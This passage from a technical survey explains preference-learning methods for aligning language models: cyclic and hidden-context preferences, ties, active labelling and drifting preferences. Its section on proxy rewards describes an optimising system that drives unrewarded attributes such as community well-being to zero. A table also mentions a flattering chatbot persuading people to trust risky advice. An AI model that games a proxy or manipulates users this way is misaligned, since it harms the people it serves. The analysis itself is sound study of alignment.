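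The paper also measures how far preferences are from a single score, using the largest value of |U(x, y) + U(y, z) + U(z, x)| over any three responses. This value is zero for Bradley-Terry preferences and 2.12 for X, Y and Z. One third of it is 0.71, which means that each step of the method in this example leaves at most 71% of the remaining distance to the final proportions.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, split the preference into two parts and learn both, in a model called HRC:

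log-odds of preferring y₁ to y₂ = (r₁ − r₂) + cyclic part

The difference r₁ − r₂ is an ordinary reward model. In its simplest form, the cyclic part places each response at a point on a circle, and a response beats those up to half a turn ahead of it, so three evenly spaced responses form a perfect cycle. For the 40–35–25 groups, the ranking scores are 0.07 for X, 0.16 for Y and −0.23 for Z, and the cycle adds 0.71 to the log-odds of X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. The log-odds of X over Y are then 0.07 − 0.16 + 0.71 = 0.62, which corresponds to a 65% vote for X.

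HRC predicts preferences but doesn't produce a policy, so Huang and colleagues pair it with a training method that seeks a Nash equilibrium. In their main version, they multiply the ranking part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t in round t. The first round therefore uses only the ranking part, and the weight on the cyclic part grows gradually in later rounds.

### How much these methods gain

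Pásztor and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on prompts from HelpSteer2 and compared it with RLOO, an ordinary reward-based method, and with a standard algorithm for Nash learning. The table gives each trained model's average preference, in percent, as measured by a preference model.

| Trained model | Against the starting model | Against RLOO | Against Nash learning |
|---|---|---|---|
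| RLOO | 59.3 | – | 39.3 |
| Nash learning | 72.1 | 60.7 | – |
| Stackelberg leader | 73.4 | 61.3 | 50.3 |
| Stackelberg follower | 80.0 | 65.6 | 59.4 |

Both game-based methods beat RLOO, but the leader and the Nash policy were practically tied. The follower had an advantage, but it required generating a second answer. Asking the Nash policy to revise its own answers did not help (it scored 49.3%), so the follower's training evidently mattered. The follower could also improve answers from models it had not trained with.

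On a larger, eight-billion-parameter model, the follower's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 44.6%, compared with 35.0% for the leader and 33.4% for a version trained with DPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, the follower scored 61.9%, below the starting model's 67.5% and the DPO model's 75.2%. IFEval checks answers automatically, but language models or trained preference models judged all the other comparisons. None of these results separates the benefit of handling cycles from the benefit of a second attempt.

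Huang and colleagues first tested HRC on artificial preferences in which one response beat three others that beat one another in a cycle. HRC found the overall winner sooner than an earlier model with only a cyclic part, and its final accuracy was higher. The gains were smaller on RewardBench 2, where a reward model picks the best of four responses. With a two-billion-parameter model, HRC scored 57.6%, against 55.9% for Bradley-Terry and 56.4% for the next-best method. With an eight-billion-parameter model, it scored 71.0%, against 70.1% for Bradley-Terry.

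Those gains are about as large as the effect of minor design choices. Removing a constraint on the cyclic part lowered the score of one eight-billion-parameter version by 1.0 point and raised another's by 0.6. Policies trained with HRC did better than those trained with Bradley-Terry in comparisons judged by GPT models. With the smaller preference model, their win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark was 46.8%, against 40.9% for Bradley-Terry.

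The cyclic part is not a reliable measure of how circular people's preferences are, because it separates cleanly from the ordinary ranking only if the points on the circle average zero. In one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51), and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may have absorbed some of the ordinary ranking.

The evidence for the Markov chain is mathematical, apart from a simulation with 20 options in which its results nearly matched those of Nash learning. Koriyama and Liang prove that when the cyclic part is small, the two methods make the same correction to ordinary RLHF, to a first approximation, and that two steps are enough to capture this correction. In that case, the choice of method matters less than whether the data contain a real cycle.

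### Consistent answers that no weights can fit

Some answers look contradictory only because the developer has assumed a weighted sum. In the running example, a person might prefer both A and C to B. Under a weighted sum, preferring A to B requires a helpfulness weight above 4/7 and preferring C to B requires one below 3/7, so no weight fits both answers.

Yet the answers contain no cycle. The person may prefer either a full explanation or a clear refusal over partial instructions, which could mislead someone. If their utility is helpfulness² + harmlessness², then A and C each score 0.85 and B scores 0.72. This person can answer every question the same way each time and rank all the responses.

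A method that learns only weights can lead to exactly the wrong conclusion. Suppose, as in the earlier MORAL example, that the weight on helpfulness is equally likely to be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and that β = 10.

| Weight on helpfulness | Probability of "A over B" | Probability of "C over B" | Probability of both | Updated belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
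| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.28 |

These are the same probabilities that the method reached for a person who gave the opposite answers, preferring B to both A and C. B's leads over A and C add up to 0.1 at every weight, so reversing both answers multiplies all three probabilities by the same factor, which disappears when the method rescales them. The average weight is 0.5, so the policy trains towards B, even though this person preferred both A and C to it. Repeating both answers would only raise the probability of the weight that selects B.

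Fitting β as well would not help, because the best fit with non-negative weights would then be β = 0, which models a perfectly consistent person as someone who answers at random.

Cherukuri and Lala (2025) prove in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* that a number of comparisons proportional to d log(1/δ)/ε² is enough to recover the weights of d objectives to within an error of order ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Halving ε therefore quadruples this number. But the proof assumes that a weight vector determines every choice, apart from noise, so it gives no guarantee for the person who dislikes B.

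The model's poor fit is the warning sign. Averaged over the three weights, it gave this person's two answers a joint probability of 0.11, lower than the 0.25 from tossing a coin for each. A developer who looks only at the updated weights will miss this. The remedy is to use a more flexible utility, such as the Gaussian process in Li and Guo's method, or to fit a separate score to each response and check whether those scores predict the answers better.

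Giving each response its own score can also misrepresent preferences that contain no cycle. Suppose X beats both Y and Z with 60% of the votes, and Y beats Z with 95%. Bradley-Terry scores put Y first because its average vote share is 67.5%, compared with 60% for X, even though X beats both other responses.

### When the model cannot see why people disagree

Reward models normally receive a prompt and two responses, but an annotator's choice between the responses may also depend on who the annotator is or what instructions they had. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. Anthropic's dialogue data are an example, because a reward model trained on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons receives no label showing which task a pair came from.

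Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary preference learning then ranks responses by their average share of the votes, known as the Borda count. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average utility. Suppose 60% of annotators have a helpfulness weight of 0.7, the rest have a weight of 0.3, and nobody makes mistakes. A beats B and C with 60% of the votes, so it gets the highest score. But A is worth 0.69 to the majority and 0.41 to the minority, an average of 0.58, while B is worth 0.60 to everyone. The votes don't record how much worse A is for the minority.

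Distributional preference learning gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single number. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and models the choice as:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version predicts a probability for each of several score levels, which can represent two separate groups.

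Comparing a response with several others reveals the spread. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and add D (0.5, 0.5) to the comparisons. Everyone prefers B to D, while A gets half the votes against each of them. No single score for A fits these results, because it would have to equal both B's score and D's. If every pair among the four responses is equally common, Bradley-Terry scores predict that B beats D only 74% of the time. A distribution that puts A above both B and D for half the annotators and below both for the other half matches all three results.

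A developer can then compare responses by the low end of their ranges. A's lower value is 0.41, so a cautious developer would pick B. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied this idea to reward models trained on Anthropic's mixed data. Using a low percentile instead of the average made the models less likely to favour harmful responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a system's safeguards.

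A wide range shows that people's answers vary but not who wants what, and random errors can also widen it. The method also treats the scores of the two responses as independent, although in this example the people who value A highly are the ones who value C least. When the developer could have recorded the missing information, such as the task or the annotator's identity, adding it to the training data is a more direct solution.

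### Finding the cause before choosing a remedy

Any of the four causes can produce the same summary statistic, such as "26% of labels disagree with the majority". Researchers can usually tell the causes apart if the dataset includes repeated questions and records which annotator gave each answer.

| Cause | When the same person answers again | Further check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Some answers change, even on easy pairs | Estimate the error rate for each objective | Corrected loss |
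| Cycle | The answers stay the same and run in a circle | Ask about all three pairs several times | A method that keeps pairwise preferences |
| Non-linear utility | The answers stay the same and fit a ranking | See whether a weighted sum keeps failing on the same pairs | A more flexible utility |
| Hidden context | Each person's answers stay the same, but people differ | Fit the data separately by person or task | Record the context, or learn a distribution |

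It is better to estimate the error rate first, then separate the answers by person and task, and only then look for cycles and failures of the weighted sum. A developer who starts by looking for cycles may find ones caused by random errors, or by pooling answers from people whose own rankings are consistent. In the example with X, Y and Z, separating the three groups removes the cycle, so the developer can offer each group its favourite instead of searching for one compromise.

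Several causes can occur together, and the kidney study suggests they do, since people contradicted themselves most on the questions they disagreed about most. This overlap makes the noise correction the riskiest remedy to apply without checking. Suppose 74% of annotators always prefer a full answer to some question and 26% always prefer a refusal. A developer who mistakes part of this disagreement for error and sets e = 0.2 will train the reward model as if only 10% wanted the refusal. At e = 0.26, the minority's view has no influence.

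## Missing answers, ties and unstated objectives

The remedies for contradictory answers don't help with pairs that have no answer. Someone comparing A (0.9, 0.2) and B (0.6, 0.6) may find them equally good, be unable to decide whether A's extra help is worth the extra risk, or refuse to judge the pair. Often, nobody is asked to compare the pair. The dataset has no winner in any of these cases, but they should be handled differently in training.

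### Telling a tie from an inability to compare

A developer can test whether someone is indifferent between two responses or unable to compare them by slightly improving one. Suppose a person won't choose between A and B, and the developer raises A's helpfulness from 0.90 to 0.92 to create A+. If A and B were tied, the person should now prefer A+ to B, because any improvement breaks a tie. If the person couldn't compare A with B, they may still be unable to choose, because they may not know how much risk the extra help is worth.

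We can model such a person with a range of weights instead of a single weight, and assume that they prefer one response to another only if it scores higher at every weight in the range. A scores higher than B when the weight on helpfulness is above 0.571, and A+ scores higher than B when it is above 0.556. Someone whose weights run from 0.45 to 0.70 therefore cannot rank B against A or A+. Someone with a single weight of 4/7 (about 0.571) is indifferent between A and B but prefers A+ to B.

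The test is harder to run on real people. They have to notice the improvement, so the developer should first check that they prefer A+ to A. Random errors can also hide the result. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 20, the person with a weight of 4/7 would choose A+ over B only 56% of the time, and it would take several hundred answers to distinguish that from a coin toss. Adding a "cannot compare" button takes much less effort, although people may also press it when they mean "equal".

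### What each coding assumes

For ties and for pairs that people cannot compare, Lee and colleagues use the same coding in *B-Pref* as Christiano and colleagues.

| What happened | Usual coding | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The person finds the responses equally good | Target of 0.5 | Their scores should be equal |
| The person cannot compare them | Discard the pair | The remaining pairs show the same trade-off |
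| The person refuses to answer | Discard the pair | The refusal has nothing to do with the responses |
| Nobody asked | No label, so nothing added to the loss | The model can predict the answer from other pairs |

With a target of 0.5, the loss for a pair is:

loss = −½ log σ(r₁ − r₂) − ½ log σ(r₂ − r₁)

If a tie is counted as half a preference for each response, its loss is smallest when the two scores are equal. Two people who choose opposite responses produce the same average loss, so the model cannot distinguish a firm tie from an even split.

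Recording a tie when people cannot compare two options can create a ranking that nobody expressed. Suppose people always choose A+ over A but cannot compare either with B, and the developer records both comparisons with B as ties. If all three pairs are equally common, the fitted scores put A+ above B and B above A, and the model predicts that A+ will beat B, and B will beat A, 68% of the time.

Discarding the pairs avoids this error but removes the hardest trade-offs, as does filtering for reward-consistent pairs. The reward model will still infer different scores for A and B from other pairs, and the policy will learn from the difference.

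Refusals can bias the data in another way. If annotators mostly refuse to judge responses they find disturbing, the harmlessness model will have the fewest labels for the responses where its mistakes matter most. Asking annotators why they refused would reveal this pattern.

### When ties and skips beat forced answers

*B-Pref* tested one simulated teacher that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, however small the difference. Another called two clips equal if their rewards differed by less than a threshold, and a third skipped the question if both rewards were below a threshold. Each threshold was 10% of the current policy's average reward over a clip of the same length, so it rose as the policy improved.

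Lee and colleagues got better results with ties or skips than with the teacher that always chose correctly on the harder of the two walking tasks, which used a four-legged robot. One likely reason is that a forced choice gives a clip that earns 10.0 the same label whether the other clip earns 9.9 or 2.0, and training pushes the scores apart in both cases. A tie shows that the scores should be close. Skipping may help because comparisons between two bad clips reveal little about good behaviour.

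Pairs likely to end in ties were still worth asking about, because the uncertain pairs that gave PEBBLE its advantage on this task also produced more ties than pairs chosen in other ways.

These results are weak evidence about people who cannot compare two responses. The simulated teacher had a single true reward and could have ranked every pair it skipped. It also applied its thresholds exactly, which no person could do.

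In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) train a reward model on comparisons from earlier tasks so that it needs fewer answers on a new one. The method selects pairs of clips on which several reward models disagree, but the two clips in such pairs often looked identical to the real people comparing them. MORAL's selection rule has a similar weakness. Hejna and Sadigh let people skip difficult questions and chose more of the pairs at random.

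In the main trial, one expert user trained policies on four simulated tasks. Questions the user skipped counted towards the budget. On the two robot-arm tasks, the user skipped fewer questions with the new method than with PEBBLE. The researchers think the earlier training led the arm to interact with objects, and that this made the clips easier to tell apart.

Three more people tried a task in which a simulated arm reaches for a target, giving 48 answers for each policy. Across all four users, the new method performed fairly well until a person's answers agreed with the true reward less than 75% of the time. Hejna and Sadigh did not test a version without skipping, so their results show that people can use the option to skip but not how much it improves training.

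### Choosing which objective to label

With several objectives, a pair can have a label for one and not for another. Labelling every pair on five objectives costs five times as much as labelling them on one, so the developer has to decide which labels are worth buying. Developers can still train separate reward models when some labels are missing, because a pair without a harmlessness label adds nothing to the harmlessness model's loss.

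Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, treat each combination of a pair and an objective as a separate question. Their method, OGC-DPO, gives each question a score:

score = |q − p_k| × novelty_k

Here q is the probability that y₁ is preferred to y₂ under the current policy's implicit scores. A small model trained on objective k's earlier labels estimates p_k, the probability that a label for that objective would favour y₁. The novelty term is large when the pair would change the policy in a direction that objective k's earlier labels have not covered.

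Suppose q is 0.6 for A over B, and the estimates are 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.5, so if both objectives have the same novelty, OGC-DPO selects the harmlessness question first. Each harmlessness label then lowers the novelty of similar harmlessness questions but not of helpfulness questions. If every pair in the pool were like this one and neither objective had earlier labels, OGC-DPO would collect eight harmlessness labels before its first helpfulness label.

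The rule favours pairs on which the objectives conflict, because the policy cannot match both. In this example, no value of q could bring both gaps below 0.4. A question for which q and p_k are both 0.5 has the most uncertain answer possible, but it scores zero because the label would not be expected to move the policy in either direction.

Each round of OGC-DPO has four steps:

1. Generate pairs of responses with the current policy.
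2. Select questions one at a time, updating the novelty of the chosen objective after each selection.
3. Buy the selected labels and update the estimates.
4. Train the policy with a DPO loss for each objective that received new labels.

The last step weights every objective with new labels equally, then adjusts the combined update to reduce conflict between those objectives. An objective with no new labels contributes nothing in that round, so the choice of questions can affect the trade-off as well as the cost.

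Vu and colleagues tested this on three language models and three datasets, with two, four or five objectives. Each method received 1,800 labels in six rounds of 300. OGC-DPO chose its first 300 questions at random because it had no estimates yet. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B. Higher scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a column.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF average (2 objectives) | PKU-SafeRLHF weaker objective | UltraFeedback average (4 objectives) | HelpSteer average (5 objectives) |
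|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 9.37 | 5.43 | 79.69 | 69.46 |
| ActiveDPO | 8.56 | 1.58 | 79.63 | 69.41 |
| APO | 8.61 | 1.96 | 79.80 | 69.45 |
| OGC-DPO | 10.72 | 6.74 | 80.01 | 69.55 |

OGC-DPO had the highest average in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and the best result on the weakest objective in seven of them. The gains were clear with two objectives but small with four or five. On HelpSteer, it led by 0.09, which was less than the 0.14 standard deviation of its own score.

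Conflicting pairs made up 50–60% of those that OGC-DPO selected on PKU-SafeRLHF and 58–80% on HelpSteer. Removing them lowered the average in all nine combinations, which is evidence against discarding every conflict, as Xu and colleagues do. Some conflicts are trivial, though. In one example, two almost identical refusals to give out a senator's home address scored 1.23 and 1.48 for helpfulness, and 12.19 and 9.50 for harmlessness. A person might well have rated them equal on both.

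The experiment compared methods at the same budget, so it does not show how many labels OGC-DPO saves. It also counted every label equally toward that budget. ActiveDPO and APO needed labels for all the objectives on each pair they chose, which limited them to 60 pairs per round on HelpSteer, while OGC-DPO could spread 300 labels over many more. But annotators may spend most of their time reading the two responses, in which case a second label on the same pair takes little extra time. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that counting pairs instead of labels would be fairer if one annotation supplied every label. Reward models, rather than people, provided all the labels and most of the evaluation.

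### Acting on a partly known trade-off

Even with good questions, a developer may have to choose a policy before knowing someone's exact weights. One cautious approach is to keep every weight vector that fits the answers so far, and choose the response that could turn out least badly. A response's regret at a given weight is how far its utility falls below that of the best available response. The minimax regret rule picks the response with the smallest worst-case regret:

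choose y to minimise the maximum over w in W of [best utility at w − utility of y at w]

W is the set of weights that remain. The table applies the rule to A, B and C (0.2, 0.9).

| Answers so far | Possible weights on helpfulness | Worst regret of A | Worst regret of B | Worst regret of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | B |
| A over C | 0.50 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.70 | A |
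| A over C, B over A | 0.50 to 0.57 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 | B |

After two answers, no option is better than B at any remaining weight, so more questions about the weight would not improve this choice. The same calculation applies if the person has a range of weights rather than a single weight.

It also shows why coding an answer correctly matters. If a person says that A and B are equal, the only remaining weight is 4/7, but if they say they cannot compare A and B, the developer should keep a range of weights on both sides of 4/7.

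Like Ungredda and Branke's method, the rule has no protection against label errors, but it reveals some failures that a probabilistic method can miss. For example, the answers of the earlier person who preferred both A and C to B would rule out every possible weight, which would alert the developer to the problem.

### Soft and hard bounds

Some people find it easier to state limits than to compare responses. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which people set a target (a soft bound) and a strict limit (a hard bound) for each objective.

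Their main application is brachytherapy, which treats cancer with a radiation source placed inside the body. A doctor might want to cover more than 95% of a tumour and refuse to go below 90%. They might aim to keep the bladder's dose below 513 centigrays (cGy) and refuse to exceed 601 cGy.

The Active-MoSH method shows the person a few solutions on the Pareto front. The person then moves one bound and sees a new set. Active-MoSH treats each bound as an imprecise statement of what the person wants. If its estimate of the coverage target was 95% and the doctor then entered 93%, and both figures were equally uncertain, the new estimate would be 94%.

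Moving a bound also changes the estimated weights. Active-MoSH assumes that the person prefers the displayed solutions closest to the new bound. This assumption may be wrong if a doctor relaxes a bound only to see what would happen.

To choose which solutions to display, Active-MoSH uses a rule similar to minimax regret:

choose a small set to maximise the minimum over w of [best utility in the set / best utility available]

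In the running example, if there were no information about the weights and no bounds, the rule would choose B when it could show only one response. When it could show two, it would choose A and C, because the better of the two always has at least 92% of the highest available utility.

Another component checks whether the person's hard limits rule out a better solution. It relaxes one limit slightly and searches for a solution that would improve another objective, so the person can see what they give up by keeping that limit.

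Chen and colleagues tested Active-MoSH on data from three past patients, with one expert who had 30 minutes to find a plan. The six objectives were the dose to the tumour and the doses to five healthy regions. The researchers divided each plan's result on each objective by the result of the plan that doctors had approved, then averaged the six ratios, so a score of 1 means the two plans were equally good on average.

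| Type of feedback | Average score |
|---|---|
| Soft and hard bounds | 1.11 |
| Full ranking | 0.82 |
| Partial ranking | 0.80 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.80 |

For one patient, the approved plan covered 95.6% of the tumour and gave the bladder 457.8 cGy. With Active-MoSH, the expert found a plan with 96.0% coverage and a bladder dose of 436.2 cGy. With pairwise comparisons, the expert struggled to do better than 89.0% and 556.3 cGy. The difference between the two methods is large, but it comes from one expert and three patients. An average over six objectives can also hide a serious loss on one of them.

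The researchers also asked 21 people recruited online to choose magazine cover images that balanced realism and vivid colour. By the second round, participants had found better images with bounds than with pairwise comparisons or full rankings. The advantage over partial rankings was not statistically significant. Participants rated bounds the most expressive kind of feedback but also the most mentally demanding, at 3.75 out of 5 compared with 2.25–3.00 for the others. The researchers gave participants an editorial goal to follow, so the study did not test whether bounds help people discover their own preferences.

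To measure confidence, Chen and colleagues divided the number of the round in which a participant first saw a good image by the number of the round in which they stopped. The average was 0.80 with the search beyond the person's limits and 0.62 without it. This measure is weak because someone who first sees a good image in round 8 and stops in round 10 gets the same score as someone who first sees one in round 4 and stops in round 5.

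### Objectives that nobody included

All these methods assume that the developer has listed the right objectives. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when a reward omits something that people value. In their model, the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each one. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all increase without end. The system maximises a proxy reward that rises with some attributes and does not depend on the rest.

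Their first result is that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the system could slightly lower an omitted attribute, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one, and get a higher reward.

They illustrate the problem with a content recommender that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, and none can fall below 0. Suppose the reward counts only revenue and engagement, and the system starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), with a utility of 18. If the system lowers the two omitted attributes equally to raise the other two, utility can rise to 20, when all four are at 5. But the reward can still increase, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are both at 7.07 and the others are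 at 0. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

Their main theorem gives the condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the states that the resources allow and that are worth at least u to the person form a compact (closed and bounded) set when any lower limits on the attributes are ignored. This means that no gain the resources allow can make up for an unlimited fall in another attribute. If the condition holds, maximising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually brings utility down to u or below, for any u, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If it does not hold, there is no such guarantee.

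The proof also assumes that:

- utility, the proxy and the use of resources change continuously, and all rise with each attribute they depend on
- the proxy stays the same throughout
- the system keeps optimising until the proxy reaches its maximum, or grows without limit if it has none.

Language-model training often violates the last assumption because it uses a KL penalty. The penalty can limit the damage, but it does not train the policy to optimize for objectives that the reward omits.

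The philosopher Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the theorem does not show that optimising a proxy will make people worse off. In his example, utility is the sum of happiness and beauty, and the proxy counts only happiness. If both start at 3 units, fully optimising the proxy lowers utility from 6 to about 4.25. If both start at 2 units, it raises utility from 4 to the same 4.25, because beauty cannot fall below 0.

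Neth also argues that the condition is too strict, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If he rescales utility in the same example to lie between 0 and 1, the theorem no longer applies, but the proxy still leads to the same poor outcome. Omitting an attribute can also be harmless. If one unit of the included attribute is worth two units of the omitted one, and the system can always give up one unit of the omitted attribute to gain one of the included attribute, every such exchange makes the person better off.

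Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the proxy at regular intervals, based on the current state of the world. They show that, in theory, this can increase the person's utility even if the system behaves as badly as the proxy allows. In the recommender example, the person might check when revenue and engagement have reached 6 and diversity and well-being have fallen to 3.74, which has lowered utility from 20 to 19.5. If the person then rewards diversity and well-being instead, the system can return towards 5 on all four attributes, and another change can stop it from going too far the other way.

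The interval matters because a person who checks only after the system has finished will find a utility of 14.1. A NeurIPS review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) mentions a version of this remedy in which the system moves slowly enough for human interaction to work.

Comparisons can supply some of this correction if people judge which response is better overall, because they can then consider unlisted objectives such as honesty. They can't do this if they are only asked separate questions about helpfulness and harmlessness. But overall comparisons and regular checks both depend on people noticing what the reward omits. In the recommender example, the designers leave out community well-being because it is extremely hard to measure, so people may also notice its decline last.

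## Revising preferences that change

Suppose response A again scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for the other objective, while B scores 0.6 for both. Someone preferred A in January and B in June. A developer who trains a reward model in July can use the first answer, the last, or both, or ask again. Using both gives A and B equal rewards, which may match neither view.

How to treat two conflicting answers depends on how often people record the wrong answer and how often they change their minds. Suppose each recorded answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and there is a 5% chance that the person's real preference reversed between January and June. If A and B were equally likely favourites at the start, and the person chose A in January and B in June, there is only a 19% chance that the preference changed and a 59% chance that the person now prefers B.

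A third answer makes the person's current preference much clearer. If they pick B again in July, the chance that they prefer B rises to 93%. If they pick A, the chance that they prefer A is 86%. But even after two votes for B, the chance of a real change is only 30%, because the January answer may have been the slip. The difference matters because a slip makes only one label wrong, while a real change may put all the person's January answers out of date.

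### Reasons for changing an answer

| Reason | Example | Which answer to use |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what is attainable | The person hoped for 0.9 on both objectives until they saw A, B and C | The later one |
| Reflection | After many comparisons, the person works out how much risk they accept | The later one |
| New circumstances | News of a serious accident makes people more cautious | The later one, while the circumstances last |
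| Fatigue | By the sixtieth question, the person looks only at length | The earlier one, or ask again after a rest |
| Different annotators | A new team replaces the old one | Both, with a record of who answered |
| Influence by the system | A flattering chatbot persuades the person to trust risky advice | Disputed |

Keswani and colleagues call a change legitimate if it reflects a real development in someone's moral reasoning, and argue that training should follow it. Changes caused by tiredness or wandering attention should not affect training. But both kinds can look the same in the data. For example, some participants in the kidney study came to rely on fewer features. Their early answers are the better guide if they did so because they were tired, and their later answers are better if they did so after reflection.

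Participants who kept using many features pose a similar problem. A developer should keep asking and use the later answers if these participants had not yet formed their preferences, but can use the current answers if they were judging each case on its details. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers cannot settle such questions from choices alone, even over several sessions, and also need people's reasons.

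The reasons people give for their preferences can also be inaccurate. After the fifth session, participants scored how much each feature had influenced their choices. The scores matched actual choices least well among participants with the most stable answers, probably because these participants relied on few features but reported that more were important. The difference between groups was only borderline significant (p = 0.05) and did not appear when participants ranked the features or described their strategy in writing.

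### How quickly the kidney answers aged

In the kidney study, each model was trained on one participant's answers from a single session. For the least stable group of participants, the models became less accurate on later sessions. This trend was statistically significant except for models trained on session 2 (p = 0.06).

A second analysis by Keswani and colleagues relates the error rate to the logarithm of the number of questions since training. If the logarithm is natural, the error rate of session 1 models for the least stable group rose from about 27% at the tenth later question to 31% at the 240th. For the most stable group, it rose from 15% to 17%. The two groups were therefore already about 12 percentage points apart at the tenth question, and ageing added about four points to the least stable group's error rate in just over a week.

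This analysis also makes the least stable group look less unusual. Among participants who often changed their answers but whose session models stayed similar, the error rate rose from 17% to 22%. With session 2 models, it rose faster for the most stable group than for the least stable one. The models aged slowly, and they did so even for participants who were consistent in some ways.

### Giving old answers less weight

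A gradual change is a reason to reduce the influence of old answers without deleting them. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this with a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which the scores can change over time. To estimate the present scores, they minimise:

loss = −sum of γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here t is the time step when a person gave the answer, T is the present, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. An answer from the latest step before the present has a weight of 1, and each step further back multiplies the weight by γ. As γ approaches 1, the formula approaches the ordinary loss. Replacing r with the policy's implicit score r̂ gives non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO).

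Suppose a developer has five sessions of equal size, the preference changed after the third, and γ is 0.5.

| Session | Preference | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | 1/16 | 3% |
| 2 | Old | 1/8 | 6% |
| 3 | Old | 1/4 | 13% |
| 4 | New | 1/2 | 26% |
| 5 | New | 1 | 52% |

Discounting raises the new preference's share of the weight from 40% to 77%. If people chose A over B 90% of the time before the change and 10% of the time after it, A wins 58% of the unweighted comparisons and 28% of the weighted ones. The reward model now ranks B first, as it should, but still underestimates the strength of the new preference because the old one keeps 23% of the weight.

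Discounting has a cost if nothing changed. The amount of statistical information in weighted data is roughly:

effective number of sessions = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

For these weights, the result is about 2.8, so the five sessions give the precision of fewer than three equally weighted ones. The standard error is about a third larger than it would be if all five had equal weight.

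The more preferences change, the lower the discount factor γ should be. For policies whose scores are linear in a response's features, Son and colleagues prove a guarantee with γ = 1 − √(B / (dT)), where B is an upper limit on the total change in the true parameters and d is the number of parameters. Under this guarantee, halving the policy's shortfall takes about 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times as many under standard results for preferences that never change. The proof assumes that B is known, which would rarely be the case in practice.

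Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on Llama-2-7B with simulated drift spread over 100 time steps. In the first experiment, one reward model (PairRM) labelled the early comparisons and another (ArmoRM) the later ones. In the second, the labels favoured the more helpful response before the change and the safer one after it. When most labels reversed and the change came late, NS-DPO predicted the new preferences up to 20% more accurately than methods that ignored time. In the third, opinions on global issues shifted gradually from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO got over 60% of the comparisons right, and ordinary DPO got about 55%. Adding the time step to the prompt made no meaningful difference.

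The PairRM experiment used a γ of 0.95. If preferences changed at step 81, this discounting raised the new labels' share of the weight from 20% to about 65%. When preferences didn't change, NS-DPO did as well as ordinary DPO, even though discounting cut the information in 10,000 comparisons to the equivalent of about 3,900. That was evidently enough for this task, but a developer with a few hundred comparisons might notice the lost information.

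The test with helpfulness and safety was easier than a real case because Son and colleagues calculated γ from the known date of the change. Their formula gives comparisons from just before that date less than 1% of the weight of the newest ones, so it almost removes the old preference. A developer who knew the date could delete the old data instead. All the experiments measured how well a model predicted labels on given pairs. None tested what the model wrote or involved people whose preferences actually drifted.

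Before giving older answers less weight, a developer should check that people's preferences have changed. When Meta's reward model went out of date, the old answers apparently remained valid, so giving them less weight would have wasted useful data. A developer can test for change directly by asking the same people some of the old questions again. If they give the same answers, the developer should keep the old answers at full weight and collect comparisons of newer model responses.

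Discounting older comparisons can also shift the trade-off between objectives when nobody's preferences have changed. Suppose a team collected harmlessness comparisons in the first three of five equal-sized sessions and helpfulness comparisons in the last two, then pooled them. If each session counts half as much as the next, harmlessness falls from 60% of the total weight to 23%, only because the team asked about it first. The team can avoid this by discounting within each objective and then rescaling the weights to restore the 60/40 split.

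### Detecting a change during optimisation

A fixed discount reduces the weight of old answers whether or not anything has changed. Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts*, look for signs of change first. In their evolutionary method, a person regularly ranks five solutions while the search is running. The optimiser works on a list of active objectives, which may include some that the person doesn't care about and leave out others that they do. The method then follows these steps:

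1. Ask the person for a new ranking.
2. Find the objectives whose values best explain the order. One version tests each objective separately. Another fits a model to all of them and repeatedly removes the least useful.
3. If an objective from step 2 is not on the active list, add it and treat this as a sign of drift.
4. If there is a sign of drift, discard the earlier rankings. Otherwise, add the new ranking to them.
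5. Fit a utility function to the rankings that remain, and use it to guide the search until the next one.

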